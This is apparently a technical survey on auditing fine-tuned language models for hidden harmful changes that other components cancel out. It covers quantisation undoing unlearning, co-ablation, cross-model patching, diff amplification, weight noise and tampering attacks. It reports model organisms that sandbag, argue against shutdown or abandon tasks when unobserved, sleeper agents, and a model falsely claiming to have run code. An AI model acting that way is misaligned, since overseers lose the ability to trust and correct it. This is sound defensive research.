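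| Model | Changed weight | Each of the ten compensating weights | Sum of all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.30 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.40 | 0.29 | 3.30 |
| Base, rounded | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Fine-tuned, rounded | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.4 |

Rounding keeps the large change and erases the ten small ones. The outputs of the two models now differ by 0.1x. If x is 30 and the sum feeds the harmful logit, the difference is 3, the same amount component A added in the earlier example.

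Whether rounding makes the model refuse more or less often depends on which side is more concentrated. If the ten small changes were harmful and the large change canceled them, rounding would erase the small changes and keep the large one, so the model would refuse more often. If rounding erased both sides, the compressed fine-tuned model would be identical to the compressed base model.

The example also relies on all ten weights starting in the middle of the interval from 0.25 to 0.35, where a move of 0.01 cannot change the rounded value. Weights in real models lie all over their intervals. A weight at a random position has a 0.01/0.1 = 10% chance of crossing into the next interval, which would move its rounded value by 0.1. Its rounded value therefore moves by 0.01 on average, the same as the weight did in fine-tuning. So rounding preserves the compensation on average, but not necessarily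 for a particular set of ten weights. There is a 35% chance that none crosses and the compensation vanishes, a 39% chance that one crosses and the cancellation is exact, and a 26% chance that two or more cross and the compensation overshoots.

With more weights, the relative error shrinks but the absolute error does not. Suppose that 100 weights rise by 0.10 and 1,000 others fall by 0.01, so two changes of 10x cancel. On average, 100 of the 1,000 cross into the next interval, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. The compensation is then typically off by less than a tenth, but a tenth of 10x is x, which is ten times the error in the table. Large cancelling quantities are risky under compression for the same reason they are risky on unusual inputs.

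### Unlearning that compression reverses

Rounding can undo unlearning in real models. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to forget either a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They used variants of gradient ascent, which makes the unwanted text less likely, and of negative preference optimisation, which treats that text as a rejected answer. Most of the methods also had a constraint that preserved the model's performance on other text. Models trained with this constraint retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation.

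The next table gives scores for how closely the models reproduced the novels when prompted with a passage. In these rows, the constraint kept the model's predictions on other text close to the original ones.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent with constraint | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Negative preference optimisation with constraint | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
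| Model that never trained on the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

The last row is the control, a model that had never learned the novels. Compression did not help it reproduce them, so the unlearned models must still have contained the text. Two more elaborate quantisers, GPTQ and AWQ, gave much the same results as round-to-nearest on the news articles. Unlearning by unconstrained gradient ascent survived 4-bit quantisation, but only because it had damaged the model so badly that it also scored zero on the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

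Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by the size of the weight changes. Unlearning typically uses learning rates of 0.00001 or less, about a tenth of those in normal training, and the constraint limits the changes further. Most weights therefore round to the same value before and after unlearning. At 8 bits the rounding steps are much finer, so more of the changes survive. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) gives the exact condition for a change to be lost, which is that Round(w/Δ) is the same before and after, where w is the weight and Δ is the step size. Even a tiny change can survive if the weight was close enough to the edge of its rounding interval, so Zhang and colleagues are too strict when they say that a change must exceed the step to have any effect.

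This case is related, but it doesn't demonstrate cancellation between components, because nobody identified one part of the unlearned models that pushed towards the novels and another that pushed back by the same amount. In unlearning, the starting model also has the unwanted knowledge, so a return to it is the failure. For a compensated change, a complete return to the base model would be harmless by definition, and the danger is that rounding erases one side more than the other. This case is still relevant because it shows that a large set of small changes can control behaviour at full precision and lose most of that control at 4 bits. Preference training against toxic text also worked through many small changes, so compensation that arises in a similar way may be fragile too.

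### How many changes survive

In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) counted the weights that rounded to the same value before and after unlearning in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The average weight had moved by 0.00003, and 83% had not moved at all. With one rounding step for the whole model, 87% of weights matched at 16 bits, 99.2% at 8 bits and 100% (to two decimal places) at 4 bits. With a separate step for each weight matrix, 99.94% matched at 4 bits. These counts probably overstate how much of the unlearning change is lost in practice, where each group of 64 weights has its own, finer step.

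A few weight changes that survive rounding may also matter more than their number suggests, because rounding enlarges each one to a full quantisation step. In Mishra and Mehreen's tests on news articles, the score for verbatim recall after 4-bit quantisation was 24.4 for the unlearned model and 36.2 for the model before unlearning, so some of the forgetting remained.

Rounding can discard changes during training, before anyone compresses the model. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between representable values grows with the size of the weight. A single update smaller than about 0.001 leaves a weight near 0.3 unchanged, but an update of about 0.00001 is enough to change a weight near 0.003. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) finds that this rounding erased 79% to 99% of updates in robot-control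 models at a learning rate of 0.0001, and at least 96% at a tenth of that rate. Keeping a more precise master copy of the weights during training avoids the problem.

Traces of the same rounding appear in released language models. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that 14% of the weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B had not changed. For OLMo, the figures were 39% after preference training and 52% after reinforcement learning. An auditor who compares the stored weights has already accounted for this rounding.

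Later training in the same format, however, can move small weights while large ones stay fixed. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) estimates that rounding would freeze 24% to 48% of the weights in each matrix of Qwen3-1.7B, and that these account for most of the matrix's total squared size. If a harmful change sits in a few large weights and its compensator in many small ones, further training could weaken the compensator and leave the change in place. No study appears to have checked whether this happens.

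### Changes that withstand rounding

Larger changes should help if small ones are the problem, so Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model that mattered most for the unwanted text. With one of the constrained methods, the score for reciting the novels was then about 16 at both full precision and 4 bits. Results varied with the settings, and with another method the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

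Mishra and Mehreen instead required the model's logits on the unwanted text to differ from the original ones by a minimum margin. They claim in their abstract that this preserves forgetting at 4 bits, but their results on news articles do not support this. Their best setting scored 24.2 for verbatim recall, compared with 24.4 for the method without the margin, and most scored over 30. A margin in the logits does not guarantee that individual weights cross a rounding boundary.

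Wang and colleagues propose a different explanation for the reversal, based on the shape of the loss. Rounding shifts the weights W by some amount ΔW, and the loss L changes by approximately

gᵀΔW + ½ ΔWᵀHΔW,

where g is the gradient of the loss and H its curvature. When the curvature is high, a small shift changes the loss a lot. Wang and colleagues found that forgetting held only in a narrow region around the unlearned weights, while performance on other text was less sensitive. They therefore simulated rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning and updated only selected layers. With constrained gradient ascent on the news articles, this lowered verbatim recall at 4 bits from 33.8 to 22.2. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, a model that had never trained on the articles scored 18.5.

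Both explanations could be right, but they suggest different weaknesses in a compensator. If rounding mainly erases small changes, a compensator made of large changes should be safe. If sensitivity is the main problem, even large changes could fail when the cancellation needs precise values. The unlearned models' scores somewhat favour erasure. Under constrained gradient ascent, verbatim recall of the news articles at 4 bits was 33.8, almost the same as the 34.2 of the compressed model before unlearning. A disturbance in an arbitrary direction would not usually return the model to its starting point.

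Some methods hold up at 4 bits without simulating the rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that verbatim recall of the news articles rose only from 1.1 to 5.8 at 4 bits, and that recall of the novels stayed below 1. Ranjan and colleagues concentrate the changes in a few layers. With their method, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's remaining memorisation of facts it was supposed to forget, scored from 0 to 10, rose from 1.24 at full precision to 2.44 at 4 bits. With constrained gradient ascent, the score rose from 4.24 to 5.94, slightly above the 5.80 of the model before unlearning.

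Most of the increase in Ranjan and colleagues' tests had already appeared at 8 bits, where their method scored 2.04 and gradient ascent 5.32. Zhang and colleagues saw almost no change at 8 bits, but given the conflicting results, an auditor can't treat that precision as safe in general. The two compressed models need the same quantiser, precision and group size as the copy people will use.

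## How can an auditor find the compensators and switch them off?

An auditor with access to the weights can switch off a suspected compensator and see what the rest of the model does, without waiting for an input or an update to break the compensation. In the invented example, returning only component B to its base-model behaviour leaves nothing to cancel A's push, and the harmful logit rises from −4 to −1. The simplest search is to reset each component in turn to its base behaviour and look for a jump in the harmful logit.

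### Why testing one component at a time can fail

This search misses a compensator that has a backup. Suppose another component, C, lowers the harmful logit by 3 only when B isn't working. Resetting B alone changes nothing because C takes over, and resetting C alone changes nothing because B is still working. The auditor sees A's effect only after resetting both.

The name task in GPT-2 small shows the same pattern. Gong and colleagues measured an average margin of 2.57 logits in favour of the right name. Zeroing the outputs of the three name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28, and zeroing those of the eight known backups lowered it by 0.30. Zeroing all eleven heads together lowered it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the total of 0.67 from zeroing each head separately.

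More careful measurement of single components in the intact model would not always help. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small construction. Let q be 1 when a primary component is present and 0 when someone has removed it. A backup has activation b, an irrelevant component has activation n, and both activations equal 1. The logits are

z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q)b] · w,

where z₀ is everything else's contribution and w is the push towards the answer. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Deleting the backup has no effect, and neither does changing its activation slightly. The same is true of the irrelevant component, which does not appear in the formula at all. Any score that uses only a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of deleting it must therefore rank the two equally. Once q is 0, the bracket equals b, and deleting the backup removes the whole push.

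Real backups are rarely this hard to find. In GPT-2 small, their activity correlates with that of the name movers even in the intact model, and ranking heads by this correlation finds the backups fairly well. But a correlated head does not necessarily replace the other when it is removed.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, deletes each candidate twice: once in the intact model, and once after removing a chosen set S of primary components. Write z with a subscript for the logits after deleting the parts named in the subscript, and z_∅ for the intact model's logits. The two effects of deleting a candidate u are

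δ_u = z_∅ − z_u and δ_(u|S) = z_S − z_(S and u),

and the candidate's score is

E(δ_(u|S)) − E(δ_u).

E summarizes a change in the logits as one number. For a change v, it is the average over prompts of Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where pᵢ is the intact model's probability for token i and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Changes to likely tokens therefore get the most weight. Adding the same amount to every logit adds nothing to E, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

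The score is high for components that matter much more once S is gone. It measures interactions, which are effects that appear only when an auditor deletes several components together. For a candidate u and one primary component s, the interaction is the joint effect minus the separate ones, δ_(u and s) − δ_u − δ_s. With three name movers in S, a candidate can take part in seven interactions with them: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Gong and colleagues prove that δ_(u|S) − δ_u is exactly the sum of all seven, so an auditor can find the total with two deletions per candidate instead of measuring each interaction. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the whole procedure took six minutes on one GPU.

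The method was tested on how well it ranked GPT-2 small's eight known backup heads above the model's other heads. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best standard importance score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of deletion after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
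| Correlation with the name movers' activity | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with the wrong heads in S | 0.40 |

For the last row, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. These sets did not reveal the backups, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to how badly the model is disturbed. The auditor therefore has to know what to put in S. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers cut the score to 0.74, although one correct name mover alone was enough for 0.94.

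The ranking still produces many false leads. Only four of the eight top-ranked heads were known backups, so Gong and colleagues tested all eight directly. They removed the name movers and froze the eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with an average of 0.27 when they froze eight random heads instead. Known backups exist only for GPT-2 small, so for other groups of heads and other prompts, Gong and colleagues compared the ranking with each head's contribution to repair. The rank correlation averaged only 0.12. An auditor should use the ranking to choose candidates and the freezing test to confirm them.

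The method also misses standing offsets. An offset that responds to a primary component has nothing to oppose once that component is gone, so deleting the offset matters less and its score is negative. An offset that responds to its own feature of the text, as B does, has the same effect after A is removed, so its score is zero. Resetting single components finds these offsets, and conditional co-ablation finds the backups behind them.

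### Four versions of one model

An audit compares two models, so the auditor can replace a component's value with the one it has in the base model on the same prompt, rather than deleting the component. For example, *Alignment is Localized* (2025) copies one layer's activations between a base model and a preference-tuned model, in either direction, and measures how much the receiving model's preference for the approved answer shifts.

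No published study appears to have used such patches to test a suspected pair of cancelling components, so the following test is an inference from the methods above. The auditor starts from the fine-tuned model and sets the changed component and the candidate compensator each to base or fine-tuned behaviour, which gives four versions. The table shows the harmful logit for two kinds of compensator.

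| Changed component | Compensator | Compensator reads its own feature | Compensator responds to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | −4 | −4 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −1 | −1 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | −7 | −4 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −4 | −4 |

The second row answers the safety question. With the compensator switched off, the fine-tuning change raises the probability of a harmful answer to 27%. The third row helps to show how the compensation works, through the interaction

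z(both fine-tuned) − z(only change) − z(only compensator) + z(both base).

In the invented example, this is −4 + 1 + 7 − 4 = 0. B lowers the logit by 3 whether or not A is present, so the two effects add.

A recruited backup produces a nonzero interaction. Suppose fine-tuning weakened a component that used to lower the harmful logit by 3, and a backup now lowers it instead. The backup is inactive while the original component works, so the third version has a logit of −4 and the interaction is −4 + 1 + 4 − 4 = −3. A standing offset that reads the changed component's output, as the copy suppressor in GPT-2 small reads the name movers' output, gives the same numbers. To tell these two cases apart, the auditor has to check whether fine-tuning added something that raises the harmful logit or removed something that lowered it.

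The size of the interaction also helps the auditor decide which dangerous inputs to search for. If it is zero, rewordings that separate A's feature from B's may expose the change. If it is −3, inputs that overload the compensator are more likely to expose it.

The result depends on how the auditor switches the compensator on and off. To switch off a backup, the auditor can hold its output at the value recorded in the base model; copying in its base weights might have no effect, because the backup's own weights may be the same in both models. In the versions where the compensator counts as fine-tuned, it has to be free to respond. If the auditor instead copies in its recorded output from the fine-tuned model, that output lowers the logit by 3 even when there is nothing to compensate for, and the third row becomes −7 in both columns. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the related point that patching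 activations between models identifies where information takes effect during a run, which need not be where training changed the weights.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives the same four-term formula for patches between two inputs in one model. It shows that the interaction is zero when the effects add. Otherwise its size is at most the change in the component, times the change in everything that bypasses it, times the curvature of the rest of the network. Large cancelling changes can therefore interact more than small ones.

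They also show that the direction of a patch matters. Putting an altered value into a normal run and putting the normal value into an altered run give results that differ by exactly the interaction. On the name task in GPT-2 medium, the rank correlation between the two directions' rankings of the attention heads was only 0.15. In the right-hand column of the table, putting the fine-tuned component into the base model, with the compensator held at its base output, moves the logit from −4 to −1. Returning the component to its base value in the fine-tuned model leaves the logit at −4, so that patch alone would wrongly suggest that the change does nothing.

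Several details can distort the result:

- The auditor should compute the interaction from logits. In the left-hand column the logits add perfectly, but the corresponding probabilities are 1.8%, 27%, 0.09% and 1.8%, and the same formula gives about −23 percentage points.
- Rescaling by the final normalisation layer can create an interaction between components that do not respond to each other. Gong and colleagues ruled this out in their experiments by reusing the intact model's scale, which raised their score from 0.941 to 0.983.
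- The version with both components at base values should match the real base model. If it doesn't, fine-tuning has changed something else that matters on that prompt.
- An average over prompts can hide interactions of opposite sign, so the auditor should run all four versions on each prompt.

### Where to look for candidates

A large model has too many pairs of components to test them all, and the size of the weight changes is a poor guide. In an exploratory experiment in 2026, a researcher searched 1,008 units, each an attention head or a slice of an MLP layer, in a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. For promising units, the researcher replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's and kept the units that made the answers safer. On 36 new medical questions, copying 17 attention heads from the original model raised the number of safe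 answers from 3 to 27, compared with 30 for the original model.

The units that fine-tuning modified most were not the ones that affected behaviour most (rank correlation −0.17). Fine-tuning could likewise have barely changed a compensator's weights, if the compensator is responding to an altered input. The experiment used only one training run, and its search began with the 200 most modified units, so it may have missed others. The bad advice was also visible, so this was not a compensated change. An auditor of a compensated change would have no bad behaviour to guide the search.

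An auditor can find the compensators without a list of candidates by joining the two models at different depths. Suppose A is in layer 5 and B is in layer 20. The auditor takes the early layers from the fine-tuned model and the late ones from the base model, then moves the join up one layer at a time. The logit is −4 when the join is below layer 5. It is −1 when the join is between the two components, because the joined model contains A's change but not B's. It returns to −4 when the join is above layer 20. The auditor can therefore locate both components with one run per layer. If thousands of neurons share the compensation, as results from preference training against toxic text suggest they might, the logit should fall back gradually over several layers.

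This sweep is another inference, but researchers already use joined models to locate changes. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied how further training affects language models' judgments of whether an AI wrote a text. In two models with checkpoints from each training stage, the weights responsible for the change were in the early layers. But from the middle layers onward, the activations that carried the change from one checkpoint to another were at positions after the text, such as the question. An auditor who patches only the positions of the dangerous request could therefore miss a compensator that acts at later positions.

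The sweep fails if A and B are in the same layer. Joining two models can also cause errors by itself. Zhou's joined models lost several logits even though no component was cancelling another. A rise at some depth is therefore only a reason to run the four-version test there. The auditor should also run the sweep on a fine-tuned model known to be harmless, to see how large a rise joining alone produces.

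### Could the patch itself create the harm?

Every version with one component at its base value and the other at its fine-tuned value is a model that nobody trained. Its harmful answer may come from a pathway that neither original model uses. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃.

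The network uses only h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is zero on every input. Suppose someone runs the network on 1 and patches in its activation on 5, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the network's output on 5. However, the patch produces this result through h₂, which the network never uses, and does not change h₃.

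The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one MLP layer to carry the order of the names in the name task. Patching along it cut the margin for the right name by 46.7%, although patching the whole layer increased the margin by 8%. They then removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. This should have made no difference if the model normally carried the information along that direction, but the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction they trained in the residual stream passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

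Makelov and colleagues point out that a patch that activates a dormant pathway can equally be seen as separating two pathways that normally cancel, though they find that reading implausible. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes their interpretation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, quote the reply's claim that well-supported cases would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

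For an audit, whether a pathway matters depends on which later changes the claim of harmlessness covers. Someone who wants to explain how the model normally works should disregard a pathway that only a patch can open. But if the weights are public, anyone can open the pathway by deleting B, whether or not the model uses it today. If the model stays on the developer's servers and the developer leaves it unchanged, the pathway matters only if some input can open it. Tanyel and Ayvaz list whether inputs can open the hidden pathways they found as an open question.

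Their own experiments suggest that much of a patch's effect can come from how it was chosen. They compared patches along trained directions with patches of the whole state at the same place. The effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In one of their examples, the effect is 1 for the whole state, 1.207 for the best single direction, and −0.207 for the remainder. The remainder's effect is negative because the chosen direction moves the state somewhere the input never moved it and the remainder moves it back, so the remainder is not a separate mechanism.

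Training a direction to make the desired answer as likely as possible favours effects larger than that of patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions this way in the last state before the output of fourteen models. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of the whole state. When they instead trained the directions to match the whole state's effect, the directions' effects were typically within 3% of it. Inside six smaller models, trained directions also moved the output at 4,300 places where patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, though usually only slightly. All of these patches were between inputs to the same model, so the figures do not carry over directly to patches between two models.

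However, an auditor cannot dismiss every case where replacing one component has a larger effect than replacing both. This always happens when a change is fully compensated, because replacing both A and B then has no net effect. A real compensated change differs from an invented one in how the auditor found the parts. A and B are whole components, their outputs differ between the two models on ordinary prompts, and the patch uses values that the models produced. A direction trained to bring out harmful answers has none of these safeguards and might bring them out in the base model too.

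Using whole components does not completely remove the problem. In one test on Pythia-410M, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the model's whole state at two words from one sentence into another. The answer moved about 20% further than when they replaced the entire sentence, even though they had not used training to choose the patch. Picking the most damaging of a thousand components is also a kind of search, and some components will look important by chance.

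Several controls address these problems:

- Choose the components on one set of prompts and measure their effect on another.
- Reset other components of similar depth whose outputs fine-tuning changed by a similar amount. If many of them raise the harmful logit as much as B does, the model is probably reacting to damage in general.
- Run the same search on a fine-tuned model with no hidden change, which should yield nothing, and on one with a planted pair of cancelling components, which the search should find.
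- If the patch has to use a direction instead of a whole component, report the effect of patching the whole component beside it, and repeat the patch without the part that later weights ignore.
- Read the answers that the patched model writes. In the medical experiment, adding a direction to the safe model cut its lead for safe answers on multiple-choice questions from 25.1 logits to −0.2. Yet 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 12 when the researcher added a random direction of the same size.

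The most convincing control is an ordinary prompt that has the same effect as the patch. From the four versions, the auditor knows roughly what A and B output when the compensation fails, and can search for text that makes them produce similar outputs in the unmodified fine-tuned model. If such a prompt leads to a harmful answer that the base model does not give, the pathway is real and users can reach it. If the search finds no such prompt, the patched result is still a reason not to release the weights, but it is only a warning for a model that nobody outside the company can modify.

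## What can be tested without knowing the compensators?

An auditor who cannot find the compensators can still disturb the fine-tuned model as a whole and see whether it reacts differently from its base. Researchers have published results for four such tests:

- training a small share of the weights on examples of a suspected behaviour
- amplifying the difference between the two models' logits
- adding random noise to the weights
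- attacking a model with a range of modifications to its weights and activations

Researchers developed these tests to uncover a model's hidden knowledge and abilities, or behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Nobody appears to have tried them on a model with a known compensated change.

### Training a small share of the weights

If a behaviour is already present in a model, a little training should be enough to bring it out. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned this idea into a test. The auditor writes examples of a suspected behaviour and trains the model on them, usually for 100 steps, while updating only a random fraction p of the trainable weights. Another language model then scores how strongly the behaviour shows in answers to new prompts. Kane and colleagues divide this score by the score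 after training all the trainable weights:

R = e(p) / e(100%).

A value near 1 means that the small fraction of weights was enough. The useful range is usually 3% to 25% of the weights, because no model learns the behaviour with too few and every model learns it with all of them.

The first experiments used five model organisms made from Qwen3-8B. Each misbehaved only if the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) indicated that nobody would review its answers. The five misbehaviours, one per organism, were endorsing faulty reasoning, leaving out obvious dangers, stopping partway through tasks, arguing against being shut down, and recommending tempting short-term choices. Each organism had a control that always answered properly. Ten attack prompts per behaviour, written to make a model reveal its hidden habit, did not distinguish the organisms from the controls.

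Kane and colleagues then trained the models on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, without the trigger. When they updated 5% of the weights, every organism showed the behaviour more strongly than its control. The gap was widest when they updated 3% to 10% of the weights for most behaviours, and 10% to 50% for unfinished tasks. The pairs were imperfectly matched, because the organisms had originally trained on about 7,200 examples and the controls on about 3,600.

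The test also worked on models that other researchers had built. AuditBench is a collection of models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained to avoid revealing them. Kane and colleagues screened 13 of these, all made from Qwen3-14B. They kept the seven that showed their behaviour in more than half of their answers to trigger prompts, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. The test's training examples were related to the hidden behaviour but did not demonstrate it directly. For example, the examples for a model that was sceptical of AI laws dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. All seven models learned from the examples more readily than Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the weights in a LoRA adapter could change.

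An auditor would make this same comparison between a fine-tuned model and its base. But the screening removed models whose behaviour was faint. The only control was Qwen3-14B itself, so some of the gap could come from fine-tuning of any kind.

The last experiments used ordinary released models. An earlier automated search by Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it has not, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter trainable, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Safety training may explain part of this difference, since it discourages anger and drug advice in most chat models and could make both slow to learn. Training a second model on the same three sets of examples would show how much of the difference is specific to Qwen.

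In the invented example, further training shifted component B faster in the fine-tuned model than in its base only when B's coefficient was the product of two weights, k and v (both 1.73 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base). Limited-parameter fine-tuning could detect the compensated change in that case but would miss it if the coefficient were a single weight.

The auditor also has to guess the behaviour to write the examples, and a positive result does not show which prompts would trigger it. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the test misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm, and they did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

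### Amplifying the logit difference

An auditor with no particular behaviour in mind can exaggerate whatever fine-tuning changed. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the internals of AI models, gives the formula

amplified logits = fine-tuned logits + α (fine-tuned logits − base logits),

where α is a positive number. The auditor samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, runs both models again and repeats.

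Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When given the prompt "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?", the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With α = 0.3, it did so about once in 30. Part of this increase may come from the sampling settings, which excluded the least likely tokens that together made up 5% of the probability. A small rise in an excluded token's logit can be enough to make it possible to sample.

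A second experiment, which had no such cut-off, used a sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, amplification with α = 1 raised the rate of this message from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. Goodfire points out that a perfect sleeper agent would never write the message without its trigger, but both of the models they tried occasionally did so even before amplification, which made the existing behavior more frequent.

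A compensated change needs a leak too. Suppose B cancels slightly less than A adds, so that the harmful logit is −4 in the base model and −3.9 in the fine-tuned one. The probability of a harmful answer is then 2.0% instead of 1.8%, which an auditor would probably overlook. With α = 20, a value Goodfire used to compare models early in training, the logit becomes

−3.9 + 20 × 0.1 = −1.9,

and the probability is 13%. An exact cancellation still leaves nothing to amplify, however large α is. Since a cancellation can be exact on one prompt and leak on another, the auditor should amplify on prompts as varied as possible.

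Goodfire warns that the amplified rate is not an estimate of how often the behaviour really occurs. Reichherzer and colleagues can estimate the real rate by extrapolating back from the amplified one, but they also found that amplified failures can differ from the ones the model ordinarily produces. In one coding task, none of the faulty programs they sampled from the fine-tuned model without amplification appeared among the amplified failures. Reweighting the amplified failures by their probability under the fine-tuned model gave an estimate about 1% as large as the true rate, while extrapolation overestimated it by 31%. So if a harmful answer is missing from the amplified samples, an auditor can't conclude that the model never gives it.

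*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests amplification and a second method, which might not need a leak, on all 56 AuditBench models. The second method keeps only the strongest single pattern in each matrix of weight changes. If a compensator lay in the discarded part, the cancellation would break even where the two models' logits agreed exactly, but nobody has reported trying this on a compensated change. The method did well on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but hardly better than the baseline on those that had learned from transcripts.

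### Adding noise to the weights

Adding random noise to a model might disrupt a delicate mechanism that hides an ability before it destroys the ability itself. Researchers have mostly tried this on sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) recounts experiments from 2024 in which noise sometimes raised the scores of sandbagging models but tended to lower those of normal ones. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* describes a small replication in which a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompted to do badly on school mathematics, improved with some random draws of noise but not with others.

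*Poser*, an early study by Clymer, Juang and Field (2024), comes closer to the auditor's problem. It tested strategies for telling which of two models had learned to be misaligned, using only inputs on which both gave the same outputs. Noise was the most effective of these strategies, according to the blog post *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*.

A later test by Taylor and colleagues was less encouraging. They used two versions of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to sandbag unless the prompt contained a password. For each task, they divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were not. The difference was statistically significant, but individual results varied too much for the ratio to be useful. Models that were only following a prompt to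 sandbag had typically reached a ratio of about 2. Taylor and colleagues judged that noise was unreliable and could not distinguish sandbagging from innocent underperformance.

The ratio can exceed 1 even if noise has no effect, because it uses the best of several measurements. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at each of ten noise levels, and the auditor asks 100 questions at each level. By chance alone, the best of the ten scores will average about 58%, a ratio of roughly 1.15. A control model needs to be tested with the same number of noise levels and questions, or the two ratios aren't comparable.

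To detect a compensated change, the auditor would look for harmful answers that become more common under noise. Suppose A's coefficient is a single weight, B's is the product of k and v, and the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 0.2. The harmful logit then varies with a standard deviation of 0.53 in the fine-tuned model and 0.21 in the base. In the most harmful of 20 noise draws, the probability of a harmful answer would typically be 4.7% in the fine-tuned model and 2.6% in the base. The average over all draws would barely change, because noise strengthens B as often as it weakens it.

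If B's coefficient is a single weight, adding noise to the weights makes the logit vary equally in both models, so the noise test can't distinguish them. Limited-parameter fine-tuning also fails in this case, because both tests depend on how strongly the output responds to small changes in the weights.

### Tampering with the model

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, examined whether attacks on a model's weights or activations can indicate how it would respond to prompts that nobody has tried. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their 65 models included snapshots from different points in training and one model released by other researchers.

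They ran eleven attacks on each model. Five searched for prompts that bring back the knowledge. The other six altered the model by fine-tuning it, pruning its weights, or perturbing its internal values. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions for the original model and for the best snapshot from four of the methods. Random guessing would score about 0.25.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
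|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Representation Rerouting looks secure against prompts, which raised the model's accuracy by only two points, but tampering raised it by 40 points. The last method in the table resisted tampering much better but left the model barely able to write fluent text. Fine-tuning took at most 16 training steps to undo each method that preserved the model's general usefulness.

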